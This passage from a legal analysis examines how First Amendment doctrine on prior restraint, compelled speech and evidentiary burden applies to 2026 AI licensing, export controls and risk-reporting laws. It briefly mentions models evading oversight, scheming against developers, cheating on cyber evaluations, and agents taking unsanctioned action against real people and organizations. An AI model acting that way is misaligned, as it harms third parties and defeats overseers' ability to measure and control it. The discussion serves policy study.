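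The summaries of internal risk, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule, are somewhat more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge. Like the child-safety assessments, they deal with harm that has not happened. But the statutes specifically mention the risk of a model getting around oversight, which has nothing to do with harmful speech. Even under the child-safety ruling, then, a state may be able to make companies measure and report that risk.

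The agencies would also have to keep the summaries secret in practice. In the donor case, California had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 confidential forms on a public website. A similar leak would help a developer argue that its reports to the state were not really private.

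## Licences and government approval before release

A developer can carry out every duty described so far and still choose when to release its model. Under a licensing law, it would have to wait for an official's permission. The government could punish the developer for releasing an unlicensed model even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Many products already need government approval before they can be sold. A drug company can't sell a new medicine until it satisfies the Food and Drug Administration that the medicine is safe and effective, and the agency's review often takes most of a year. A similar requirement for AI would depend, more than any other duty, on whether releasing a model counts as protected speech. If it doesn't, Congress could copy the drug system, and a court would ask only whether the requirement had a rational basis. If it does, the law would resemble the English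 system, in force until 1695, under which printers needed a licence to publish.

New York and Illinois require large developers to keep disclosure statements on file, which is a mild form of licensing. Since no official judges the model, a challenger would probably have to show that the state had refused or delayed a filing for an improper reason.

### The presumption against prior restraint

Courts distrust prior restraints more than later punishment, partly because censors have an incentive to refuse approval. An official will be criticized for approving something harmful, but the public rarely learns what was wrongly blocked. An AI licensing office would have an even stronger reason to refuse, because one mistaken approval could contribute to a catastrophe.

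A Minnesota law treated scandalous and defamatory newspapers as a public nuisance, and a state court used it to shut down Jay Near's paper, which had accused Minneapolis officials of protecting gangsters. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. It held that officials who thought Near had lied about them could sue him for libel, but the state could not silence him in advance. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the government could still block publication in exceptional cases, such as to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

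The Nixon administration tried to use that exception in the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. It lost 6–3. A short unsigned opinion held that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraints, and each justice wrote separately. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Lawyers often quote this as the test, but only one other justice joined his opinion. Some justices in the majority stressed that Congress had never authorized a court order blocking publication in such a case.

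In 1979 the government persuaded Judge Robert Warren, of a federal trial court in Wisconsin, to stop *The Progressive*, a small magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had pieced it together from public sources and interviews. Warren doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at home, but he thought it could help another country build one sooner. He could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which authorizes injunctions to protect nuclear secrets. About six months later, a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled.

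A judge who is asked to block the release of a model that helps people make biological weapons could find *The Progressive* a closer precedent than the Pentagon Papers case, because the danger would be technical and nobody could undo the release. But *The Progressive* is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Blocking a model may likewise achieve very little if a rival has already released one with the same abilities.

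### What a licensing scheme must contain

The Supreme Court allows some systems of advance review. Ronald Freedman, who managed a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state conceded that the board would have approved it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Court reversed his conviction because the procedure was heavily weighted against exhibitors. If the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to go to court and could not show it in the meantime. In one earlier case, an exhibitor had taken six months to win.

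The Court required three safeguards. The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the First Amendment does not protect the film. Any hold before the judge rules must be brief, with a limit fixed in advance. The judge must also rule quickly. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), a case about customs officers seizing allegedly obscene pictures, the Court read the customs law to give the government 14 days to go to court and the judge 60 days to decide.

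A separate line of cases requires licensing laws to set definite standards. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), an Ohio city let its mayor decide which newspapers could put vending racks on the pavement, with almost no standards to guide him. The Court allowed the newspaper to challenge the ordinance without applying for a permit, reasoning that a publisher who fears an unguided official may soften its coverage to please him. It contrasted this with the building permit a newspaper needs for a new printing plant, because officials can rarely use the building code to control what a newspaper prints.

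The Supreme Court requires fewer procedural safeguards when officials do not judge content. Chicago requires a permit for gatherings of more than 50 people in its parks, whatever their purpose. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that the city did not have to go to court each time it refused a permit, though it still needed clear standards and effective judicial review. The same distinction would apply to AI licences. Refusing a licence because a model can break into computer networks by itself looks more like Chicago's rule, while refusing one because of what the model tells people looks more like Maryland's film censorship law.

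The Ninth Circuit's withdrawn opinion in *Bernstein* shows how an export-licensing system can fail these tests. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought that exporting encryption software was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the rules gave them little other guidance. They had 90 days to act, but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the president. A rejected applicant could not get meaningful review in court. Judge Fletcher found that the scheme gave officials boundless discretion and lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Those parts of her opinion follow Supreme Court cases that are still good law, so a developer could make the same argument about export controls on models. The current export statute also exempts most licensing decisions from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, although a company could still bring a constitutional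 claim.

The government's best answer may be *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), a Second Circuit case. The defendants sold software that issued instructions to buy and sell currency futures, and advertised that customers should follow them without using their own judgement. The court held that the sellers had to register with the federal commodities regulator. It reasoned that the instructions worked like commands to a machine, even though a person carried them out. A state could argue the same about a model that guides a novice through a laboratory procedure. But the ruling does not cover most chatbot use, because most users read the answer and think about it.

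### Licensing models and classifying research

*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) compares two ways the government could control dangerous AI: licensing models before release and classifying research about how to build them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team supervised the project, and the team describes the analysis as a starting point because constitutional law is outside its expertise.

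The argument for treating the two differently is sound. Classification would stop researchers from telling each other what they had discovered, which is a prior restraint of the kind in *Near*. People write training algorithms in programming languages, discuss them and teach them at universities, so the First Amendment probably protects publishing them. The Atomic Energy Act treats certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody produces it. Mark doubts that a court would accept an equivalent for AI without hard evidence of danger. In September 2025, the paper said that AI had not demonstrated destructive power comparable to a nuclear bomb's. OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported that their agents hacked into other companies' systems. Those reports strengthen the government's case for controlling such agents much more than its case for suppressing a scientific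 paper on how to train them.

Licensing a model restricts its release, not discussion among scientists. Mark considers it an administrative prior restraint, which can be valid if it includes safeguards like those in *Freedman*. A licensing scheme that a court considered content-neutral could omit some of these safeguards. Mark argues that safety tests mainly look for dangerous conduct, such as a model scheming against its developers. He cites the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests, as an example of real censorship.

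Mark also acknowledges two weaknesses in that argument. Most safety tests score text, so a judge might well call them content-based. Changing a model to pass one test can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers have found that training a model to write insecure code can make it give malicious responses in unrelated conversations. A developer could use that finding to argue that a licensing office would end up changing answers it had no right to judge.

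Mark's argument is weaker where it relies on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* to show that a licensing law could rest on speculative future harm. The law in *Holder* did not require anyone to get permission before speaking, so the case may not lower the burden on a government that wants to stop a release in advance.

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that Congress need not wait for courts to decide whether weights are speech, and should include First Amendment protections in any scheme that licenses them. This is sensible, because a scheme without safeguards could be struck down years after the government had come to depend on it. Safeguards such as deadlines and published standards would also be good practice even if models were ordinary products.

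The *Freedman* safeguards would help protect a licensing law from a free-speech challenge, but they put the burden of proof on the government. Regulators of dangerous products usually want the manufacturer to prove safety, so any remaining doubt keeps the product off the market. Under *Freedman*, a film can be shown unless the government proves its case. Because nobody fully understands what a frontier model can do, the burden of proof could decide many cases. A legislator who is confident that model weights are not speech might reasonably prefer a system like drug approval and accept the legal risk.

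### Federal review in 2026

President Trump's June order, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), states that it authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It directs the National Security Agency to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary review would miss models from companies that declined, and that 30 days might not be long enough to find the risks.

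The 30 days run before a developer releases its model to "trusted partners", not before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no limit on how long only those partners may have access. A developer and the government could therefore restrict a model to them indefinitely. The article also argues that the president could not have made the review mandatory without statutory authority. On that view, a developer forced to seek approval would have a strong claim without relying on the First Amendment.

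On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a statute that did give it some power to require licences. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about Mythos 5, a model available to selected users, and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards for the general public. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it could give access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) that the company responded by suspending the models for everyone. Officials feared that hostile users could get around the safeguards.

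Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department likely relied on its power to tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to control chip sales to China, but it had never used one so broadly. It did not publish the letter or its reasons.

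Anthropic could have objected to the letter on the ground that a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction does not obviously cover weaknesses in a model's defences against hackers. It could also have made a free-speech claim, which would have depended on whether a court saw the models as speech. If the court did, the letter would have been hard to defend, because there was no published standard, no deadline and no duty on the government to go to court. The government would have replied that it was controlling a hacking tool, and courts usually defer to it on national security.

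The dispute ended without a ruling. In late June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that officials had evaluated the risk of the models being diverted, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release, an arrangement close to the review that the executive order had called voluntary.

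OpenAI's experience was similar but quieter. On June 26 it limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and objected to making such a process the long-term default. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published the same day, argued that the voluntary programme had turned out to be involuntary preapproval. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

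In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework that the executive order had called for, but did not publish it. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. He accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to secret and unlimited discretion. He imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered. Londono (2026), in the libertarian Cato Institute's *We’re Setting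 Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, also warned that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk.

Conner is right about the danger of secrecy. *Lakewood* involved the same danger, because nobody could tell whether the mayor was applying a rule or favouring his friends. A court would still want proof that a developer cannot release a model without approval. OpenAI's delay is some evidence of that, but a company can also delay a release to keep good relations with an important customer.

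### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company to delay a model, even forcefully, but they may not use threats to suppress speech that they could not ban directly. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what they had done about the listed books. The commission had no power to ban a book and said it was only giving advice, but the Supreme Court held that it was running a system of censorship.

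In *NRA v. Vullo*, the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's insurance regulator, had privately told executives at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that this, if true, was coercion. It considered her words and tone, whether she had power over the executives, whether they took her words as a threat, and whether she had mentioned consequences.

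On these factors, OpenAI would have had a plausible but incomplete case in June. The administration had power over the company and had used similar power against a competitor two weeks earlier. OpenAI said publicly that it would have preferred a wider launch, but it described a request, and neither its statement nor Conner's account identifies an official who threatened it. Anthropic might have had a stronger case. Bove, citing Politico, writes that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. If officials asked first and sent the export letter because he refused, the request would look much more like a threat.

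Even clear coercion would not be enough for a First Amendment claim. Officials in both *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* were accused of trying to suppress speech, whereas an official who bullies a carmaker into delaying a new car may exceed her powers without censoring anyone. If the administration pressed OpenAI because GPT-5.6 was good at breaking into networks, a judge could treat the case the same way, leaving the company to argue that no statute allowed the pressure. The claim would be far stronger if officials had asked the company to change how a model discusses politics. Conner suspects that they might ask for such changes, since Trump has issued an executive order against what he calls "woke AI".

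The September 29 accord between Trump and six AI companies looks more like a real agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the companies promised to work with independent auditors and to keep their systems from hacking into others. Those promises mostly concern conduct and do not make a release depend on official approval. According to Reuters, the White House announced on December 3 that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. A deadline does not make an agreement coercive, but punishing a company for missing it might, if the government was really retaliating for the company's speech.

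The Straits Times also reports that Trump was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. Its members could express any opinion about a model if the board only gave advice. But the arrangement would start to resemble Rhode Island's if companies learned that an unfavourable opinion from the board led to an export letter.

### Proposals to block or ban models

A statute would supply the missing authority, and it could also set public limits on what officials may consider. The Senate draft that Stan described would let the federal government block unsafe models. Such a power is easier to defend than a licence if developers may release a model until the government acts, because official inaction then leaves them free to publish. Much would depend on how the statute defined "unsafe". If it meant a measured ability to attack computer networks unaided, a court might review the power much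 as the Supreme Court reviewed Chicago's park permits. If officials could decide what "unsafe" meant, they could block a chatbot because they disliked its political slant, and a developer could rely on *Lakewood* to challenge the power before anyone used it.

If the federal government has power to restrict models, Conner wants that power to be temporary and subject to public disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a way for Congress to override the president. These limits would remove much of the discretion he objects to. But under judicial review, a developer may still have to sue and wait, as film exhibitors did in Maryland. To satisfy *Freedman*, the statute would also have to require the government to go to court and prove its case.

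Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a different plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The waiting period should be the easiest of his restrictions to defend against a free-speech challenge. It applies to a company's internal use of its own model, so it doesn't delay speech to anyone outside the company. If the statute fixed the period, officials would have no discretion to abuse. A power to block training is harder to defend, because an official would have to decide which training is risky. The developer could argue, drawing on Bambauer's theory, that the state was stopping it from creating knowledge.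 Still, a training run is an industrial process that doesn't communicate with an audience, and the government often stops dangerous experiments. The developer's argument would be much stronger if officials blocked training because of the opinions in the data.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The outright ban is not a licence, because no official would decide case by case who may speak. A developer challenging the ban could not simply invoke *Freedman* and would have to argue that it restricts too much speech.

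*City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994) would help challengers if models were speech. A Missouri suburb had banned almost all signs at people's homes, and Margaret Gilleo wanted to put a small anti-war sign in her window. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it closed off an entire means of communication, even if it did not target any particular message. The government would answer that people would still have today's chatbots and every older means of expression. That answer would be weaker if the list of precursor traits also covered models people already use, as Reason argued in November.

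Some of the traits have more to do with speech than others. A ban on systems that copy themselves onto other computers would raise few free-speech problems, while a ban on unusually persuasive systems would target their effect on listeners' minds. The pause on development would also need an exception for published research, because a scientist who describes a new training method is communicating with other scientists. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. That ban has the best chance of surviving a free-speech challenge because it would mostly restrict what machines do to other machines.

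### One licensing scheme, item by item

Suppose Congress created an office that had to approve every frontier model before release. In the first draft of the bill, the office approves a model if release is "consistent with public safety and the national interest". It has 90 days to decide and can extend that deadline. A rejected developer can appeal to the head of the office and then sue. The table compares that draft with one written to satisfy *Freedman*.

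| Safeguard | First draft | Revised draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definite standards | "Public safety and the national interest" | Published thresholds for two abilities: helping a novice make a biological weapon, and breaking into well-defended networks unaided |
| Short, fixed deadline | 90 days, which the office can extend | 30 days, with no extension |
| If the office does nothing | Release remains illegal | The developer may release the model |
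| Who has to go to court | The developer | The office |
| Who has to prove the case | The developer | The office |
| Prompt decision by a judge | No deadline | 60 days, after which the hold ends |

Under the revised draft, a developer that submits its model on March 1, 2027 can release it after March 31 unless the office has sued by then. If the office sues on the last day, the judge has until May 30 to rule, so the longest hold before a ruling is 90 days. If the judge sides with the office, the developer cannot release the model while it appeals.

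The two thresholds might not need the same procedure. The network test measures what a model does to computers, so under *Thomas* the office could probably refuse a licence on that ground and leave the developer to sue. The full safeguards would be wise for the weapons test, because it measures what a model tells a person.

Thirty days is longer than the 14 that the customs officers got, but evaluators may need weeks to discover what a model can do, whereas a censor can watch a film in an afternoon. A judge would probably take that into account if the office could explain how it used the time. Congress could also let developers submit a model before they had finished preparing it for release, so that much of the testing would be done before the 30 days began.

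The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with safety. If the office's experts can't tell whether a model would help a novice, the office loses and the developer can release the model. Congress could reduce this problem by separately requiring developers to run specified tests and hand over the results, since a duty to test is much easier to defend than a licence. The office would then have evidence to take to court, and could penalize a developer that had skipped the tests.

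Even with these procedures, the AI office could block a particular model only by persuading a judge that the government may forbid it, and it would need evidence of the danger. Maryland, similarly, could use its board only against obscene films, which the First Amendment does not protect.

The government would also have to explain why it could not act after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off the same day, so a judge might see little need for a licence if the regulator could get an emergency order. Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. The government's argument for advance approval is therefore strongest for open-weight models, but their developers also have a stronger argument that releasing a model is publishing.

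## What the government would have to prove

When a law faces intermediate or strict scrutiny, the government must produce evidence that the danger is real and that the law reduces it. Such evidence is hard to produce for an AI catastrophe because none has happened.

### How courts treat predictions of harm

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. The state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm, but argued that its legislature could predict that such a link existed, based on competing psychological studies. Justice Antonin Scalia rejected that argument because the law restricted protected speech based on its content, so California had to identify an "actual problem", and any uncertainty in the evidence counted against the state.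 Most of the studies showed only correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The researcher California mainly relied on conceded that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects as the games.

Calvert, Bunker and Bissell argue that the majority set an exceedingly high standard for social science, perhaps too high. But Scalia did not say that a state must wait for casualties, and such a rule would be dangerous for AI. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration only after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They argue that, for AI, acting only after a disaster may be too late.

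California had borrowed its argument from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*. Congress had made cable companies carry local television stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise lose viewers and fail. The Court sent the case back for more evidence in 1994, then upheld the rule 5–4 in 1997. It asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether the judges would have made the same prediction. The Court considered Congress better equipped than judges to collect and weigh large amounts of data (Washington Legal Foundation, 2011). Scalia rejected the comparison with *Turner* because the cable rule was content-neutral and faced only intermediate scrutiny.

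The Court deferred to the government on a content-based law in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. The government did not have to prove that teaching a terrorist group to negotiate peacefully had ever led to an attack. Because concrete evidence about foreign threats is often hard to obtain, the Court accepted the government's judgement that such help could free the group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate.

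The Supreme Court combined the two kinds of deference in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred companies from distributing TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data. The Court answered that Congress could act on a reasonable inference that China might, even if it had not done so yet. All nine justices voted to uphold the law. However, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny because it considered the data concern content-neutral, and it stressed that its ruling was narrow.

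A state would be unwise to rest its case on expected deaths. Supporters of AI regulation often argue that a small chance of an enormous loss justifies action, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million deaths is, on average, a thousand deaths. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), which upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders. The main opinion weighed the gravity of an evil, discounted by its improbability, against the loss of free speech. The Court has since abandoned that approach for people who urge others to break the law. The government can now punish them only if they intend to cause lawbreaking that is imminent and likely. In *Brown*, the Court also refused to let legislatures remove protection from a kind of speech by weighing its value against its social costs.

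### States and federal agencies

A state legislature can reasonably ask for *Turner*'s deference when it defends a content-neutral duty, such as adding a safeguard against unassisted computer attacks, but it would still need a good record. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), a case about 35-foot buffer zones around abortion clinics, the Court applied only intermediate scrutiny. Massachusetts still lost because it had not considered less restrictive measures that other places had used successfully.

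If a state makes companies publish opinions about risk and a court applies strict scrutiny, *Brown* is the closer precedent, and *Humanitarian Law Project* would not help the state much.

How much courts defer to a federal agency depends on what it regulates. If Congress authorized the Commerce Department to restrict models that foreign governments or terrorists could misuse, judges would probably defer to the department's assessment of the threat. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit upheld the TikTok law even on the assumption that strict scrutiny applied. An agency that requires disclosures for consumers can expect less deference. In 2012 the same court struck down the Food and Drug Administration's graphic cigarette warnings, partly because the agency's own analysis predicted that the warnings would lower the smoking rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

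Whichever government defends the law will have little trouble showing that its interest is important. The Court has accepted aims as modest as preserving access to broadcast television, according to the Lawfare article. It will be harder to show that frontier models endanger people and that a particular duty would help.

### Evidence on computer attacks

The government's best evidence concerns attacks on computer networks. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published the results of its hardest simulated attack in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The target was the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no weakness planted for an attacker to find.

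Each model started with a connection to the network but no password, and was given only the objective of gaining control of the Windows computers in the research department. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

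This is much better evidence than California had in *Brown*. The researchers measured the dangerous act itself, and the older model's failures show that the task was not easy. These abilities are also developing quickly. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete a simpler, weakly defended network, and that model succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

A challenger would start with the test conditions. A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network had automated security software but no human defenders, and the testers had switched off one of Windows' main protections for stored passwords. OpenAI's safeguards were also off, so the public would use a more restricted product. AISI had also reported in July that it found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so a challenger could question what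 any single score measures.

These objections weaken the claim that the models could break into any company they chose, but the government doesn't need to prove that. It has to show that the models' hacking ability is serious and growing, and other tests support this. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular tested models on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

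Real incidents would probably persuade a judge more. Besides the break-ins OpenAI and Anthropic have reported, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine tests took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. That looks like an "actual problem". A challenger could fairly reply that none of these incidents came close to the scale of harm the state laws treat as catastrophic.

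### Evidence on biological weapons

The evidence that models help people make biological weapons is more mixed. In 2025 the nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators published a test of practical virology questions. Expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent. This shows that a model can outperform experts on questions about laboratory problems, but not that a novice who reads its answers can do the work.

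Active Site, a research nonprofit, examined that second question in a randomized trial in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. One group could use language models, while the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core steps, compared with 7 percent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not statistically significant either.

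A challenger would rely mainly on this trial, since it is the kind of causal study that California lacked in *Brown* and it found no clear effect. The government would answer that too few people finished the trial to rule out a real benefit, and that the models tested are now more than a year old. Both points are sound, but they show only that the question is open. Under *Turner*, a legislature could still infer a danger from the test scores and the rapid improvement of models, but under strict scrutiny the state would need newer trials, because uncertainty counts against it.

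The state could avoid that burden if it persuaded a court that the assistance is not protected speech. When the Supreme Court let New York keep sexual magazines from minors in 1968, it required only a rational basis for the law, even though studies had not shown that the magazines caused harm. The same standard could apply to a law that covers only help integral to the crime of making a weapon. It would not apply to a duty to publish a risk report, because the report is the company's own lawful speech.

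### Evidence from inside the companies

Much of what is known about the newest models comes from their developers or from evaluators the developers let in. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index of model abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8).

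Lorica (2026) describes the limits of this estimate in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, unlike much real work. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

The finding gives lawmakers a reason to legislate early, even though it does not prove that a model will hurt anyone. A danger that seems remote when they debate a bill could be real by the time the law takes effect. A court could accept the finding as such a reason under *Turner*. But in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A state could not ask a judge to rely on material that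 neither of them had seen. In *TikTok*, the Court based its decision on the public record alone, and Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns.

The developers' own risk reports help both sides. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but said it was plausible that the company had passed that mark. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. A state could use the comparison to argue that the public gets a more confident account than the evidence supports. A challenger would call the difference trivial and quote METR's review of the August report, in which METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic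 risk from the company's July models was low, though it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An earlier review supports the state's case more strongly. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a previous Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small, loosely worded staff survey. This finding is evidence that companies can publish weak arguments about their own safety and that outsiders can find the flaws.

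The chief executives' statements would make good quotations in a brief but are weak proof. In September, Amodei argued that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and called for the industry to slow down. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Courts generally let a party use a company leader's statements against the company, and Musk's support would embarrass SpaceXAI if it argued in court that the dangers were imaginary. But the statements are policy opinions from people with a commercial interest in the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan for mandatory testing "regulatory capture". An executive who wants Congress to require testing also has not conceded that California may compel him to write a report.

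OpenAI's own assessment would be stronger evidence. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI was the company best placed to make this finding, which is specific and runs against its commercial interest. But OpenAI was also admitting uncertainty, so the assessment would help a state more under *Turner* than under *Brown*.

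### Whether the laws fit the danger

A challenger would next argue that the laws miss many dangerous models because the thresholds measure computing power and revenue, which are only stand-ins for danger. Protein-design tools usually take far less computing power to train than a frontier language model, yet some could be useful to a weapon maker. AISI has found that leading open-weight models perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An ability that only a large company has in January may therefore be available that summer from a smaller company, which would not have to publish a risk summary.

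How much this matters depends on the level of scrutiny. In *Brown*, the Court applied strict scrutiny and said that California's failure to restrict cartoons and other violent media was enough to defeat the law, because the state had singled out game sellers without a persuasive reason. In *TikTok*, it applied intermediate scrutiny and held that Congress need not address every part of a problem at once. The states have good reason for their thresholds, because new abilities have tended to appear first in the largest models and a revenue threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would very probably accept the thresholds, although a legislature would be safer if it reviewed them as training methods changed.

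The exemptions are a bigger problem for the duty to publish. SB 53 leaves the federal government's lawful activities out of its definition of catastrophic risk, which is easy to defend because a state has little power over them. The redaction clause is harder to defend, because METR's experience suggests that a company could remove most of the informative evidence from a risk summary to protect trade secrets. A challenger could compare this to the California games law, which let a child have any violent game that a parent, or even an aunt or uncle, agreed to buy. Scalia thought that was no way to address a serious social problem. The state would reply that redactions reduce the burden on the company, and that METR could still publish its main conclusions.

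The challenger would then propose other ways to reach the same goal, such as ordinary liability, which compels no speech because victims sue after a model hurts them. But liability works better as a supplement to a safety law than as a substitute, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns, and victims of a computer attack may never learn which model the attacker used.

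Voluntary testing is a more serious alternative. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) drew on a pilot exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary federal guidance issued in October. In *Brown*, the games industry's voluntary ratings helped defeat the law, even though about 20 percent of under-17s could still buy games rated for older players. The Court held that the government has no compelling interest in closing every gap of this kind.

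One developer missing from a voluntary program matters more here than one careless shop did in *Brown*, because a single model could contribute to a catastrophe. SpaceXAI was not among the four participants in METR's pilot, and Anthropic kept the right to redact what METR published about it. A state that documented these gaps would have a good answer to the argument that voluntary measures are enough.

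Confidential reporting is the alternative most likely to defeat a publication duty in court. METR reached its most useful conclusions by examining private data, and a state agency with the same access could learn more than the public can from a redacted summary. But publication lets researchers with different expertise check a claim, lets customers act on it, and keeps an agency from quietly ignoring a warning. The state would need evidence of these benefits, because a judge could otherwise assume that the agency would do its job.

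A government could also test models itself and publish what it finds, as AISI does. That would burden developers' speech very little, but it requires access that ordinary customers don't have. AISI, for example, tested OpenAI's models with their safeguards disabled. A state that wanted to replace company reports with its own would have to require developers to give its evaluators this kind of access.

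### One duty under three tests

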